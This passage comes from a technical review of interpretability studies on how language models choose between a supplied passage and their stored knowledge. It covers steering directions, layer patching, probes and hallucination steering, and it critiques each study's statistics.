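Natural conflicts are awkward to study because the questions and passages differ between cases where a model follows the text and cases where it doesn't. Minder and colleagues avoided this with their paired prompts, which differ only in the instruction. If the text claims that the capital of France is London, the right answer is "Paris" when the model is told to ignore the text and "London" when it is told to follow it.

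The main collection had false paragraphs, written by a language model, that covered 23 kinds of fact. In one paragraph, the Finn Pasi Rautiainen is an honorary citizen of Tunisia. Minder and colleagues counted a case as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions, so a model that always copied from the paragraph would score zero. After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B scored 85 to 95 per cent. Llama also reached about 88 per cent without fine-tuning when the prompt began with ten solved examples.

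A model that can do this has to find the stored answer, find the text's answer and settle on one of them. To locate these steps, Minder and colleagues patched the outputs of attention blocks at the last prompt token, copying them from the run with one instruction into the run with the other. Trying every combination of 32 layers would take billions of runs, so they used a search that grows only in proportion to the number of layers:

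1. Patch all layers from the bottom up to some layer, and raise that upper limit until the other run's answer becomes readable somewhere in the network.
2. Raise the lower limit for as long as the answer stays readable. What remains is a short block of layers.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, patch those too, one by one, until it wins at the output.

To read a middle layer, they used a method that makes the model itself translate a hidden state into words.

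In the fine-tuned Llama, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Those layers could have been carrying the answer itself or only the instruction about which answer to give. When the patch came from a run in which the model followed the text, the patched model gave the text's answer little probability until after layer 24. If layers 12 to 16 had supplied an answer such as "London", it should have been readable much earlier. Minder and colleagues infer that these layers pass on the instruction and that later layers, above all layer 24, retrieve the answer it calls for.

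On this account, both answers remain available to the model, but not necessarily together in the last token's state. The choice between them comes first, and the other answer may never reach the last token. It remains available in the weights or in the states of earlier tokens.

### A knob at layer 16

Minder and colleagues then trained a single direction $u$ at layer 16 by the subspace editing described earlier. If $u$ really carries the choice, it should work without any instruction in the prompt. They therefore removed the instruction and set the state's position along $u$ to a fixed value $k$:

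$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h + k\,u$$

In Llama, $k = 6$ stood for following the text and $k = -6$ for ignoring it. (In Mistral the signs are reversed, and in Gemma the values are 150 and −100, so the numbers can't be compared between models.)

The fine-tuned Llama scored 83 per cent with this edit, compared with 95 per cent when it had the instruction, which is high for a change to one dimension out of 4,096 in one layer. The result also counts against the strongest form of the takeover view, because setting one number made the model give its stored answer in most cases, even though the false paragraph was still in the prompt with no instruction to disregard it.

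The same direction worked in models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 73 per cent with the edit, well above its score with written instructions. The base model did even better than the fine-tuned one when its prompt contained solved examples. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only teaches a model to set it. Across versions of Llama, accuracy on the task correlated at 0.91 with the distance along $u$ between the states the two instructions produced.

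Without examples, however, the base model scored zero. Minder and colleagues attribute this to its lack of training in following instructions, but its prompts also used a chat template, which base models rarely see. The edit was also less effective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, whose weights had probably moved furthest from those of the model that supplied the direction.

The edit was more effective when the model could copy the answer directly. In an arithmetic version of the task, the text might state that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, which the model only has to repeat, or that 5 + 1 = 8, which it has to use in a further step. The models generally did better when they only had to repeat the answer. The direction may therefore control copying more than the use of a text as evidence.

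A more basic doubt is whether models use this direction without an instruction. Minder and colleagues found it by contrasting two instructions. A model that reads a false passage without either instruction could choose a source in some other way, even if intervening along $u$ can override that choice.

### Reversing the representation shift

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained a direction without any such commands. They took questions that a model answered correctly alone and in four paraphrases, but answered falsely after a false passage. At one layer, they subtracted the average state with the passage from the average state without it:

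$$v = \bar{h}_0 - \bar{h}_c$$

This vector $v$ is the average representation shift with its sign reversed. When the context conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, adding a multiple $\alpha v$ to the last prompt token's state moves that state back towards the no-context state, and subtracting $\alpha v$ moves it further away. Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity, excluding the final layer because the difference there may reflect only the finished answer.

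They compared the result with those of Minder and colleagues' method and several others. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap conflicts in which, after a push towards either the stored answer or the text's answer, the model's reply contained only that answer.

| Model | Stored answer: no edit | Stored: Minder and colleagues | Stored: Lou and colleagues | Text's answer: no edit | Text's: Minder and colleagues | Text's: Lou and colleagues |
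|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

The simple difference of averages did better than the trained direction in every case, and again on a second collection. On Llama, though, the sparse-autoencoder edits produced slightly more stored answers than the difference of averages, at 58.7 per cent.

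Undoing part of the average shift away from the no-context state at a middle layer brought stored answers back, so at least some of the shift influences which source the model uses. Comparing hidden states alone could not show this, because even a large shift could be a by-product with no influence on the answer.

It is less clear how specific that influence is to conflicts. Lou and colleagues also computed directions from passages that agreed with the stored answer and from irrelevant passages. These directions had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 with the conflict direction. On four collections, the irrelevant-text direction produced 48 to 82 per cent of the increase in stored answers that the conflict direction produced. Much of the effect therefore comes from undoing changes that any added text makes to the state. The match was poorer when pushing towards the text's answer. The irrelevant-text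 direction then produced at most 65 per cent of the conflict direction's increase in text answers, and on one collection it lowered their rate.

Lou and colleagues' other control, a direction from a random split of the data, had almost no effect. This is weak support if, as the name suggests, they averaged two random groups of prompts. The two averages would be nearly equal, so their difference would make a much smaller edit than $v$ at the same $\alpha$.

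The edit also does harm when no passage conflicts with stored knowledge. The models had answered every test question correctly in this condition. Pushing them towards stored knowledge should have been harmless, but it made 2 to 19 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the collection. The hidden state was probably close to the no-context average already, so the push may have carried it too far.

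A direction learned on NQ-Swap worked unevenly on other material. In Llama, it raised the share of stored answers from 16 to 84 per cent on one collection of conflicts but only from 36 to 39 per cent on another. Lou and colleagues also used it to make models rely more on their prompts in practical tasks. The gains were largest where the retrieved documents had been made to contradict known facts, and Llama's score there rose from 62 to 82 per cent. On tests of following formatting rules, Llama gained about one point or less. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a control axis "rather than a complete mechanism".

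### How many directions the choice needs

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examined a related problem in Qwen2.5-3B, where a thing has one value in one "mental space", such as a painting, and a different value in another. Editing with a difference of averages did no better than the rate at which answers flipped anyway, about 58 per cent. A trained two-dimensional subspace gave nearly full control of the answer, and a four-dimensional one gave full control.

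In the same work, three random directions of equal length, tested in the same way at the same layer, flipped between 2 and 57 per cent of the answers. A researcher who compares a promising direction with only one random direction could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Islam and colleagues argue for two dimensions on other grounds. A single direction may be enough to switch between sources, but they want to measure how much each source contributes, including in cases where the sources agree or supply different parts of the answer. Suppose that a state contains an amount $c$ of contextual knowledge along a direction $u_c$ and an amount $p$ of stored knowledge along $u_p$, at right angles to it. A measurement along any single direction $v$ gives

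$$v \cdot h = c\,(v \cdot u_c) + p\,(v \cdot u_p)$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. If $v$ points halfway between $u_c$ and the opposite of $u_p$, it measures the difference between the two amounts. The reading is then 0 both when a passage and the stored knowledge strongly support "Hendrix", with $c = p = 5$, and when neither contributes anything.

The argument is correct, but it does not count against Minder and colleagues' knob, which has to change the balance between the sources, not record the amount of each. The argument also assumes that the state is the sum of two parts, one from each source, and whether real states have this form is an empirical question.

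Islam and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that one direction isn't enough. On a one-dimensional measure, the states for agreement, conflict and the other case types overlapped, with averages near zero. They also found that the share of variation in the answer tokens' states explained by the two largest components reached 1.0 in all three models.

That figure overstates how much of the variance two dimensions explain. The researchers place the states in a matrix $H$ and apply the usual formula for explained variance to the singular values of $HH^\top$. The formula squares these values, but they are already the squares of the singular values of $H$, so the largest components get far too much weight. If three components held 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the variance, the first two would appear to explain 98 per cent instead of 90. The researchers also don't mention subtracting the mean.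 If they didn't, the component that all states share would count as variance too. A value of 1.0 therefore can't establish that two dimensions capture how the sources interact.

### Learning two directions by patching

Islam and colleagues learned the two directions using the same two kinds of instruction and a third kind. The third was to consider the context, which leaves the model free to combine both sources. A layer search like Minder and colleagues' pointed to layers 13 to 18 of Llama-3.1-8B for stored knowledge and layers 15 to 17 for the context. These are close to the layers where the earlier studies had found the conflict and the choice.

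They then edited the state $h$ from the run with both sources. In one version, they replaced only its component along $u_p$ with the component from the run that ignored the context, $h^{p}$:

$$\tilde{h}^{p} = (I - P)\,h + u_c\,(u_c \cdot h) + u_p\,(u_p \cdot h^{p})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the plane of the two directions. They trained the directions so that the model gave the stored answer when it continued from this edited state. In the other version, they replaced only the component along $u_c$ with the one from the run that used only the context, and trained for the context answer. They kept the directions at right angles throughout. Afterwards, they labelled each direction by the kind of answer it responded to more strongly.

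For each generated token $i$, the share of stored knowledge is then

$$\alpha^{p}_i = \frac{|u_p \cdot h_i|}{|u_p \cdot h_i| + |u_c \cdot h_i|}$$

and the share of contextual knowledge is the rest. With components of 3 and 1, for instance, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The score is easy to read but discards two things. Because of the absolute values, a state that points strongly *away* from the stored-knowledge direction scores the same as one that points towards it. And a share of one half means equal contributions only if a unit along one direction is worth as much as a unit along the other, which nothing in the training guarantees.

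As a check, the researchers removed the instructions and set both components to fixed values, as Minder and colleagues had done with one. The answers matched those given with the instructions 83 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the collection and which source the instructions favoured. The directions learned from two collections were nearly the same, with similarities above 0.9.

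Another check tested whether stored knowledge survives when context is added. With no passage, the average component was 0.82 for stored knowledge and 0.24 for the context. With the first 50 tokens of the passage, the values were 0.65 and 0.58, and with the whole passage they were 0.85 and 0.87. The whole passage thus more than tripled the contextual component and left the stored one almost unchanged, as the third view predicts. However, the contextual component should ideally have been zero without a passage, and the stored component's drop to 0.65 with the partial passage has no obvious explanation.

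### Agreement, conflict and the course of an explanation

With these directions, Islam and colleagues compared four question sets. In two of them, most of the accompanying paragraphs are false and contradict what the models know, and Llama's answer tokens had a larger contextual component. In the other two, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, the text more often agrees with stored knowledge, and the stored component was larger. They conclude that models rely on the text when it conflicts with stored knowledge, and on stored knowledge when the two agree.

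If this is right, Yeh and Li's view and the takeover view may each describe one type of case. However, the comparison is between whole datasets, and StrategyQA and OpenBookQA also rely more on common sense than the other two. The models might draw more on stored knowledge for that reason.

Islam and colleagues also tracked the components through longer replies, which overcomes some of the limits of measuring only at the last prompt token. They asked the models to write an explanation and then a one-word answer. In one example, the passage describes the Daily Grind Cafe as a popular place to eat lunch out and says that everyone brings their own food to a potluck party. The question is which action can help a person save money. The passage supplies the facts about the café and the party, but the model has to draw on stored knowledge for the fact that eating out costs more than bringing lunch.

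Most explanations drew more on the context at first. The contributions then became nearly equal, with stored knowledge slightly ahead. Near the final answer, the balance shifted towards the context when the two sources conflicted and towards stored knowledge when they agreed. The balance fluctuated more in long explanations. The researchers attribute this to harder questions, on which the model has to keep reconciling the two sources, but they didn't test this separately.

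Asking the model to analyse the question step by step reduced the stored component on three of the four datasets (all but OpenBookQA) and left the contextual component about the same. This modest effect fits the idea that written reasoning keeps a model closer to the text it is given.

### Steering away from unsupported statements

The most practical test concerned *hallucinations*, here meaning statements in a reply that the supplied documents don't support. In RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 replies in which people have marked such statements, the average stored-knowledge share was slightly higher in replies with hallucinations (0.54) than in faithful ones (0.51). The component measuring stored knowledge was about 6 per cent higher in hallucinated replies, and the one measuring contextual knowledge was about 4 per cent lower. We can't tell how well the share would identify a hallucination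 without knowing how much individual replies vary, but with averages this close, it is unlikely to be reliable alone.

Islam and colleagues then regenerated 450 replies while holding one or both components near their average values for faithful text. They used a larger Llama model to judge the new replies.

| Component held fixed during generation | Hallucinated replies out of 450 |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
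| Stored knowledge, at 2.1 | 202 |
| Contextual knowledge, at 1.94 | 221 |
| Both | 193 |

Holding both components fixed cut the hallucinated replies from 243 to 193, or about a fifth. Most of the improvement came from the stored-knowledge direction. The researchers report that the improvement from the contextual direction alone was just significant (*p* = 0.048, Fisher's exact test), but a standard two-sided version of that test on the counts in the table gives about 0.16. For both directions together, the same test gives about 0.001, which is strong evidence of a real reduction.

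It is harder to say whether the reduction comes from a better balance of sources, because the four conditions don't include an equally large edit along unrelated directions. Such an edit might also have made the replies more cautious or just different. An earlier method that adjusts attention and feed-forward contributions did somewhat better, with a net improvement in 73 of the 450 cases. Islam and colleagues accept that their stored-knowledge direction is therefore neither the only nor a complete cause of hallucination.

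They also acknowledge that the directions are orthogonal because they required them to be. The average overlap of 0.00 they found when they repeated the training on resampled data is therefore a result of the method. If the model represents the two sources along partly overlapping directions, as it may well do when the sources agree, the method will still return perpendicular ones and attribute part of one source's contribution to the other.

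### Length and angle in a conflict

Zhang and Lin studied the question without training any directions. They tested two explanations of how a false claim affects the model's answer. In dilution, the claim weakens the correct answer by making the hidden state vector longer. In what they call *orthogonal interference*, the claim turns the vector towards another answer without pushing directly against the correct one.

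In 1,500 runs with several kinds of false "new discovery", the correct answer's score fell sharply, mainly in the last fifth of the network. The table lists the norm ratios and cosines given earlier, along with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score's fall that the angle accounts for in a linear fit.

| Model | Norm ratio (length without the claim ÷ length with it) | Cosine of the shift with the correct answer's vector | $R^2$ |
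|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 | – |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.01 | −0.115 | 0.90 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 | 0.87 |

Dilution can't explain the collapse in Qwen or GLM, whose states did not become longer. Zhang and Lin accept this explanation for Llama, where the ratio was significantly below 1. But dilution can explain very little of the collapse even in Llama, because growth of this size would lower the correct answer's score by only about 2 per cent.

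The remaining measurement is the angle. Because the cosines are all far from −1, Zhang and Lin conclude that the model bypasses the stored answer instead of erasing it, and they call this "simulated adoption" of the false claim. They expect such adoption to be fragile, so that a small change in the text could return the model to its stored answer. Atlas similarly returned to "Stockholm" once the sentence about Milan no longer mentioned Sweden, but Zhang and Lin didn't test for this fragility in their own models.

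The high $R^2$ values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the arithmetic of the output step already ties the angle of the shift to the change in the score. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the "correct answer's vector" is probably the one for an option letter such as "B". A shift away from "B" shows that the model has changed which option it chooses, but it is little evidence about the fact behind that option. A near-zero cosine with the letter's vector therefore only weakly supports the claim that the fact itself is preserved.

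Zhang and Lin kept only the cases in which the model gave way to the claim, to isolate successful interference. This excludes the cases in which the model resisted the same kind of claim, which are the most needed for testing the third view. If a separate signal chooses between two surviving answers, the hidden states in both sets of cases should contain similar information about both answers and differ mainly in that signal.

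## What distances and directions can prove about the knowledge used

Claims about which knowledge a model used often rest on a distance, an angle or the accuracy of a probe. Yeh and Li take a state close to the no-context state as a sign that the model relies on stored knowledge. Zhang and Lin take an angle of nearly 90 degrees between a shift and the correct answer's vector as a sign that the stored answer remains. Others take an accurate probe as a sign that the property it detects affects the answer. Each inference needs more evidence than these measurements provide. Most of the objections below, and the calculations behind them, do not come from the papers.

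### A nearby state can hold a new answer

Hard questions, which a model gets wrong on its own, are the obvious counterexample to the inference that close representations mean the model used its stored knowledge. With a relevant passage, the tuned Gemma correctly answers 65.2 per cent of the hard questions in TriviaQA and 70.5 per cent of those in PopQA. Assuming every PopQA question had a relevant passage, the passages corrected the model's answer on about 47 per cent of them, yet the average probe distance between the two conditions was only 0.41.

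A passage can change the answer without moving the final state far because only one direction matters to the choice between two first words. Suppose the stored answer $a$ leads the new answer $b$ in the no-context state. The shortest shift that closes the gap has length

$$\|\Delta\|_{\min} = \frac{h_0 \cdot (w_a - w_b)}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

In the three-axis example this is 1.4, about 14 per cent of the state's length. If both replies begin with the same word, such as "The", the final state may need to change even less.

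The shifts for relevant text are also fairly large in themselves. When a probe perfectly separates two groups of equal size, the group averages are twice the reported distance apart along the probe's direction. For Llama4 on TriviaQA this gap is 0.86, and because the states had length 1, the average cosine between a question's two states is at most about $1 - 0.86^2/2 = 0.63$. This cosine applies to centred states reduced to 16 components, so it isn't comparable with a cosine between raw states, but it still indicates that the passage changed the state.

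### Answering or declining

The largest shifts may mainly reflect whether the model answers or declines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The model itself determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must encode that choice, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, since that also depends on facts about the world. In that study, a probe on the hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best baseline using only prompt features.

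Yeh and Li accept this explanation for random text. They found that refusals were more common when the with-context state had low cosine similarity to the no-context state, and they describe the shift as a move into a "refusal mode". They don't apply the same reasoning to relevant text. A model usually tries to answer with or without a relevant passage, so its states in the two cases could be close for that reason alone, whether the answer comes from the passage or from stored knowledge.

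Results from the base models support this explanation. Most of the drift caused by random text disappears in their plots, as do most of the refusals. After a random passage, the base Gemma declined to answer 3.8 per cent of the easy TriviaQA questions and 19.0 per cent of the hard ones, far fewer than the tuned version.

The same plots also give more direct evidence against inferring from closeness which knowledge the model used. The base Gemma's states lie close together whatever kind of passage the prompt contains, but the model answers 52.5 per cent of the hard questions correctly with relevant text and 15.6 per cent with random text. The model can evidently use passages very differently even when its states look about equally close to the no-context state.

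This evidence is limited because tuning changes much more than a model's tendency to refuse. A comparison within one tuned model would be better. After a random passage, the tuned Llama4 answers some easy TriviaQA questions correctly and declines others. If declining causes the drift, the states should be far from the no-context state for the questions it declines and near it for those it answers, even though the passages are equally irrelevant. The comparison should include earlier layers, because a different first word requires a different state at the final layer.

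The best defense of the confirmation view is that relevant text often fails to help the model when it needs help. Even with relevant text, the base Gemma answered 35.6 per cent of the hard TriviaQA questions incorrectly. On this account, the average shift is small because the model still relies on its stored knowledge in many cases. If so, the states for questions that stay wrong should be closer to the no-context state than the states for questions that the passage corrects are.

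Yeh and Li add that tuned models sometimes make more errors with relevant text than with distracting text. On hard TriviaQA questions, Gemma's error rate was 27.8 per cent with relevant text and 25.1 per cent with distracting text. This comparison is misleading because Gemma declined to answer 74.2 per cent of the time after distracting text. When it did answer, it was right 70 per cent of the time with relevant text and 3 per cent of the time with distracting text.

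Refusals can less easily explain the late return towards the no-context state, since the model answers in both conditions. But the last layers prepare the next word, so two runs about to produce the same word may well converge there whichever source each used. The return would be better evidence that the model used stored knowledge if it also occurred on hard questions where the two replies begin with different words.

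### Why a nearly right angle is the default

Zhang and Lin compare their cosines with −1, but a more useful comparison is with a random direction. Take two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along one axis. The cosine is then the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

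$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so this standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Almost any shift will therefore be nearly at right angles to the answer's vector, whether or not the stored answer survives. The small negative tilt is the informative part of the result. Llama's average of −0.060 is nearly four standard deviations below zero, and the averages for Qwen and GLM are even further below.

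Even a complete loss of support for the answer would produce only a small tilt. Let $c$ be the cosine between the no-context state and the answer's vector, and let $r$ be the length of the shift divided by the length of that state. If the passage removes the state's entire component along the answer's vector, then

$$\cos(\Delta, w_y) = -\frac{c}{r}$$

If $c$ is 0.15 and the shift is as long as the state, the result is −0.15, which is almost exactly the average for GLM. In the three-axis example too, removing all support for the stored answer gives −0.71, not −1.

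The same small negative cosine can arise when the shift does not specifically oppose the answer. If a shift leaves the state's length unchanged, part of it must point opposite to the no-context state. If the rest is at right angles to the answer's vector, the cosine is $-rc/2$, or −0.075 with the same values of $c$ and $r$, and the answer's score falls by half. Cosines between about −0.06 and −0.15 are therefore compatible both with a final state that has lost the correct answer and with one that has only turned towards another answer. Distinguishing the two would require $c$ and $r$ for each question.

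Real hidden states and unembedding vectors also share components, so random vectors are only a rough baseline. With multiple-choice questions, a researcher could instead measure the same shift against the vectors for the other option letters.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers on three tests of science, biology and truthfulness. The directions were nearly at right angles to each other in most of the five models, and they conclude that models keep separate subspaces for different kinds of correctness. They argue that high dimensionality can't explain this, because a single concept of correctness would have produced aligned directions. The low cosines rule out one shared direction, but they don't show that training set aside a subspace for each kind of correctness, because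 unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles by default.

To learn whether a stored answer is still present, a researcher has to look for the answer itself. One way is to train a decoder on question-only runs to pick the stored answer from several candidates, then apply it to runs with a false claim. Both kinds of run contain the question, so the decoder might learn to answer it without using the model's recall. Questions about facts the model doesn't know would serve as a control.

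Patching would add evidence that the model can use the information that remains. If cancelling the part of the shift that favours the false answer restores the correct answer, and not just any other answer, the stored fact was still available. Unlike a near-zero cosine, Minder and colleagues' knob is evidence of this kind.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can do much better than a model's own answers even when the model's output scores contain most of the same information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe on layer 18 ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

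Answers that seemed hidden inside the model could often be recovered from its own scores for "YES" and "NO". The difference between these scores already reached 0.89. It was positive for every conclusion, and moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe outperformed the scores by only 0.008.

The same could happen in a knowledge conflict. A model that always follows the passage may still give the stored answer a high score, especially for the facts it has learned best. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with the model's scores as well as its replies. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) adds that even a real advantage for the probe would not show that the missing information causes the model's errors.

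Other results differ on whether probes have an advantage. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the probability a model assigned to its own answer being correct detected failures better than a hidden-state probe, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84 against 0.58 to 0.72. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Choosing answers by Llama-3.1-8B's own probabilities gave 28.7 per cent accuracy, while choosing them by a direction learned from 50 labelled examples gave 80.4 per cent. Learning from those examples also fitted the direction to the kind of answer the test rewards, so the gain doesn't measure only what the model knew.

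As a control, they also computed the difference between a correct answer and no answer. This direction was three to five times as consistent across examples as the one between correct and incorrect answers, but in Gemma-2-2B it identified the right option only 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the other direction. It mostly reflected the presence of an answer in the prompt. A difference between hidden states with and without a passage may likewise mostly reflect the presence of the passage.

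Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the states of Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features while the model judged statements under an instruction to deceive. They ranked the features by how closely each matched a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both measures changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent.

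Even the shared features did not simply represent whether a statement was true. In one test on 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers did not become more accurate. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that a probe could read three properties of the nesting in small models trained on nested brackets, but the models used only one of them.

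### Many directions can separate the same states

A direction that separates two kinds of prompt need not be the one the model uses, because other directions may separate them equally well. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) separated reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B using either a difference of averages or a trained probe. Both methods separated them almost perfectly in the middle layers, although the cosine between the two directions fell to about 0.73. In a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning, the separation was still almost perfect, but the new directions had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the old ones. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.99, so the directions may partly track vocabulary.

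Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about interventions. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes at one layer affect the output scores. If $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and adding $v$ has the same effect as adding $v + v_0$, to a first approximation. Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. For each of five traits, such as politeness, they compared a difference of averages with a principal component. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on the text. Similar effects are also what one would see if neither vector did much, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

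The algebra alone limits what steering can prove about context. A steering vector that makes a model return to its stored answer shows that the choice between context and stored knowledge can change at that layer, but it doesn't identify the direction that normally determines the choice.

### Adding back part of a shift

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested which part of a shift changes the answer. They used a system built on Qwen3-8B that can take in a false fact either as text in the prompt or through an adapter, a small change to the weights that a second network generates from the text. They split the shift at each layer into a part parallel to the no-context state and a part perpendicular to it:

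$$\Delta_{\parallel} = \frac{\Delta \cdot h_0}{\|h_0\|^2}\, h_0, \qquad \Delta_{\perp} = \Delta - \Delta_{\parallel}$$

They then ran the question alone and added only one part to the state. At the last prompt token, adding the perpendicular part greatly increased the probability of the false answer, most steeply in the middle-to-late layers, while adding the parallel part had much less effect at nearly all layers. At the last token of the question's subject, neither part had much effect. They describe these results in detail for the adapter and draw the same conclusion for text in the prompt.

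This is causal evidence that the shift at the last token matters, which distances and probes can't provide. It is weaker evidence that the geometry is special. Adding the parallel part only makes the state longer or shorter, and each later block normalizes its input, so the effect is almost certain to be small. The perpendicular part can point in any of thousands of other directions and will usually contain most of the shift. A random perpendicular vector of the same length would be a better control.

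"Perpendicular" here also means something different from Zhang and Lin's "orthogonal". Zhang and Lin compare the shift with the correct answer's unembedding vector, while Zheng and colleagues compare it with the whole no-context state. A shift perpendicular to that state can still point towards or away from any answer.

### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to patch hidden states from runs without context into runs with a passage, one layer at a time, at the last prompt token. A patch at the final layer always restores the first word of the no-context answer, so the useful result is the earliest layer at which a patch restores it.

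Two recent studies provide most of the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches the final prompt position at matching layers and always takes the most probable next token, so any change in the answer comes from the patch. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches in both directions. As controls, it replaces a state with itself and adds random changes of equal length. It chooses its layers on separate questions before the main test.

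Patching in reverse, from the run with a passage into the question-only run, would show directly whether a state near the no-context state can carry a new answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a control that would show how much closeness matters. It replaces each successful patch with a vector of the same length at a chosen cosine similarity to the original, from 1 down to 0. If the answer changes at a similarity of 0.95, for example, a similarity of 0.9 between two states is no evidence that they hold the same answer.

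The test needs three groups of questions: easy and hard ones with relevant text, and easy ones with text that contradicts the stored answer. Scoring should separate the stored answer, the text's answer, refusals and other replies. The contradictory group needs some care, because four of the five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed the text at least 94 per cent of the time, which leaves few replies that don't follow it for comparison. The table gives one interpretation of what each view predicts for replies that follow the text.

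| Questions | Relevant text confirms stored knowledge | Supplied text takes over | A separate signal chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Same answer, with at most a small loss of confidence | Same answer, with confidence near its with-passage level until a late patch | Same answer from either source |
| Hard | The wrong stored answer returns after a patch in the middle layers | The correct answer survives until a late patch, because later layers read the passage again | The wrong stored answer returns once the patch replaces the signal |
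| Conflicting | The stored answer returns after a patch in the middle layers | The passage's answer survives until a late patch | The stored answer returns once the patch replaces the signal |

The answers to easy questions can't by themselves distinguish between the views, but they would show whether patching itself does damage. Asking these questions with random passages would also test the refusal explanation. If the last token's state encodes the decision to decline, replacing it with the state from a run without context should make the model answer again.

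The confirmation view and the separate-signal view both predict that middle-layer patches restore the stored answer. To distinguish them, the researcher could replace only the component along a direction such as Minder and colleagues' knob. If this restores the answer about as often as replacing the whole state, a signal is probably directing later layers to the stored answer. If only replacing the whole state works, the no-context state may be supplying the content of the answer as well. The researcher could check this with Wei and colleagues' method, which deletes the part of a routing direction that lies outside the space of answer content and measures the effect on the answer.

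## Which parts of the network bring in each source

Yeh and Li explain the late return toward the no-context state by saying that the last layers give more weight to stored knowledge. If they are right, some blocks in those layers must supply that knowledge. The feed-forward blocks are the usual candidates, because researchers often treat them as the model's memory and the attention blocks as the channel for supplied text. Several methods for detecting or preventing unsupported answers are based on the same distinction. It is partly right, but attention blocks also carry and store remembered facts, and feed-forward blocks also process supplied facts.

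### Recall without any text

To evaluate a claim that late layers restore a stored fact, we need to know how the fact reaches the last token when the prompt contains only a question. Wei and colleagues studied this with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" At each layer of Qwen-2.5-3B, they averaged the last-token states for two countries per continent, across three continents. The differences between the three averages define a plane, which they used to measure the answer's content.

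They then took the difference between the states for two countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China. After removing the part that lay in the content plane, they scaled the rest to length 1. (They also removed a direction that the model uses to choose between records given in the prompt.) The resulting direction $r$ distinguishes the two requests without containing the measured content. To reverse a request, they edited the state to

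$$\tilde{h} = h - 2\alpha\, r$$

where $\alpha$ is the state's position along $r$, measured from the midpoint between the two countries' states. The remaining layers then ran as usual. For each edit, eight random changes of the same length served as controls.

A request was readable in Qwen's early layers, but reversing it there had no detectable effect on the answer. The request component then grew stronger, and while the content was still forming, reversing the request began to change both the answer and the content in later layers. In a related test with two countries in each question, changing a general request direction had less effect on the answer in later layers, but changing the content still affected it. Wei and colleagues call this a handoff from routing to content.

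The pattern varies between models. The two stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and in Llama the request direction never controlled the answer over a sustained range of layers. Even in Qwen, a direction fitted to one pair of countries still had some effect late in the network.

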